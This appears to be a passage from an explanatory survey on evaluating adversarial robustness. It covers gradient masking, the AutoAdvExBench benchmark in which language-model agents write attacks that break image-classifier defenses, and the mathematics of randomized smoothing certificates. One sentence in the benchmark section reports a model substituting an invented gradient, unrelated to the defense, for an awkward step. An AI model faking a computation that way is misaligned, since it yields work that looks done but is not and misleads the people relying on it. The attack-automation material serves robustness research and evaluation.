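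Stalder and colleagues suspect some gradient masking. The preprocessor seemed to help most against perturbations larger than those used in training, but this extra advantage disappeared under their own attack. They also note that masking hinders the PGD attack used during training, which is the problem that had weakened thermometer encoding. At the usual limit, the preprocessor still raised accuracy by at least 5.5 points under every attack they tried, so some of the gain may be real. But the adaptive attack used to test the defense was weak, so 73.00% is best read as an upper estimate that could fall considerably.

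### Language models as attackers

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate them, but programs can do part of the work. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), for example, describes a program that assembles its own set of attacks from the kinds of parts that AutoAttack uses. Such a program doesn't analyze the defense's code or determine why an attack fails.

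*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents, which are language models that can write and run code and act on the results, can break defenses against adversarial examples. It contains 75 defenses, of which 51 are implementations from real research projects and 24 come from a course that teaches people to attack defenses, with code rewritten to be easy to follow. The agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions that fool the defense while staying within the usual limits on how much each image can change.

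An attack succeeds if it pushes the defense's accuracy below half of its clean accuracy. For a defense with 90% clean accuracy, the threshold is 45%. The breaks of 2020 instead compared the accuracy under attack with the accuracy the defense claimed. Cutting this defense's accuracy from a claimed 70% to 46% would have refuted the claim in 2020, but it counts as a failure under the current criterion. Attacks should not be expected to succeed against every defense, because some defenses are partly robust. For example, the network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack, just above its threshold of 43.57%.

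The agent had to work through four tasks, which show where it got stuck. The figures are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 51 real defenses:

| Task | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and get its output | 31 |
| Make the whole computation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a working PGD attack | 11 |

Most failures had little to do with attack design. The agent couldn't get 20 of the defenses to run in the required form, and no model broke any of the 16 written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Other failures came from masked gradients. In one case, the model used an invented gradient, unrelated to the defense, for an awkward step. When an attack ran but failed because of masking, the agent never worked out how to fix it.

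The first version of the paper reports that an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching exercises but only 13% of the real defenses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on the exercises (54%) but better on the real defenses (21%). In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report 79% and 30% for Claude Opus 4. Their strongest combination of agents reached 87% and 37%.

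The jump from 13% to 37% overstates the progress, because the first figure is for one model and the second is for several together. The best single model on real code went from 21% to 30%. Published attacks on some of the defenses may also have been in the models' training data, although giving an agent the attack paper did not help it much.

Taken literally, the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated is now false. A program that reads a defense's code and writes an attack for it can break 37% of a varied collection of defenses, at a cost in the first version of between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. The claim holds up better for the hardest part of the job, which is finding out why a promising attack doesn't work. Tramèr and colleagues spent most of their effort on this, and the agents failed at it. The models used date from 2025 or earlier, so the 37% figure probably understates what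 agents could do in 2026. However good agents become, their failure to break a defense will leave the same uncertainty about its robustness as a person's failure does.

### Certificates from random noise

Only a proof can rule out adversarial examples within a given distance of an image. Exact methods determine whether such an example exists, but by 2019 they had reached only networks with about 100,000 internal values. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analysed a method that works for a network of any size because it treats the network as a black box.

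Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g:

g(x) = the class that f gives most often to x + noise

The noise changes each colour value independently, with standard deviation σ. Suppose f classifies a share p_A of the noisy copies as "cat" and a share p_B as "dog", the runner-up. How far can p_A fall if an attacker adds a perturbation of length r to the image?

The answer depends on f, so the proof looks for the worst possible f. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Copies far ahead in the direction of the perturbation become more common, and copies far behind become rarer. The worst f answers "cat" for exactly those copies that lie behind, up to a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Measured in that one direction, the noise follows a bell curve, so a boundary with a share p_A behind it lies at a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) from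 the image, where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations. The attack brings the image closer to that boundary by r. The same reasoning limits how much "dog" can gain:

share of "cat" ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

share of "dog" ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ)

Here Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. "Cat" stays ahead until the two limits meet, which happens at

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

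No L2 perturbation shorter than R can change the answer of g. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64

A perturbation of length 0.3, for instance, can lower the share of "cat" to 75% at worst. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone, since f might be the worst classifier consistent with those values.

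A radius of 0.64 is small for a large image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. If the attacker changes every value by the same amount, the certificate covers changes of only 0.64/388 ≈ 0.0017 each, or about 0.4/255, which is less than half of one colour step. The usual L-infinity limit for ImageNet, 4/255, allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 6.1, almost ten times the certified radius.

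Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower bound. Even if all of 1,000 copies are classified as "cat", the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is only 0.993. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 1.23, and certifying a larger radius takes more samples. The certificate therefore holds with a chosen level of confidence, and each image requires many runs of the network instead of one.

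More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the picture. Certified accuracy is the share of images that g labels correctly with a radius at least as large as the limit. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report these results with the best noise level for each limit:

| L2 limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
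| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained ImageNet network with 55.3% clean accuracy, and it kept 28.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 limit of 3. That 28.3% is an upper bound, and the other network's 12% is a lower bound, so the real difference between the two networks may be smaller than 16 points.

On small images with an L-infinity limit, the accuracy that can be proved can be close to the accuracy measured under attack. At ε = 0.3, the most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests has proofs for 93.32% of images and 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack. The small provable CIFAR-10 network in the RobustBench table has a similarly narrow gap, but it withstands AutoAttack on less than a third of images, while the record network reaches 73.71% without any proof. The small network does worse because it has to be simple enough,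 and trained in the right way, for the proof to work.

The ImageNet figures are from 2019, and researchers have improved smoothing since then. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that trains the underlying network on adversarial examples to enlarge the certified radii. It also describes work that replaces the round noise distribution with other shapes, so that the guarantee can extend further in some directions than in others, and lists several negative results on the limits of smoothing.
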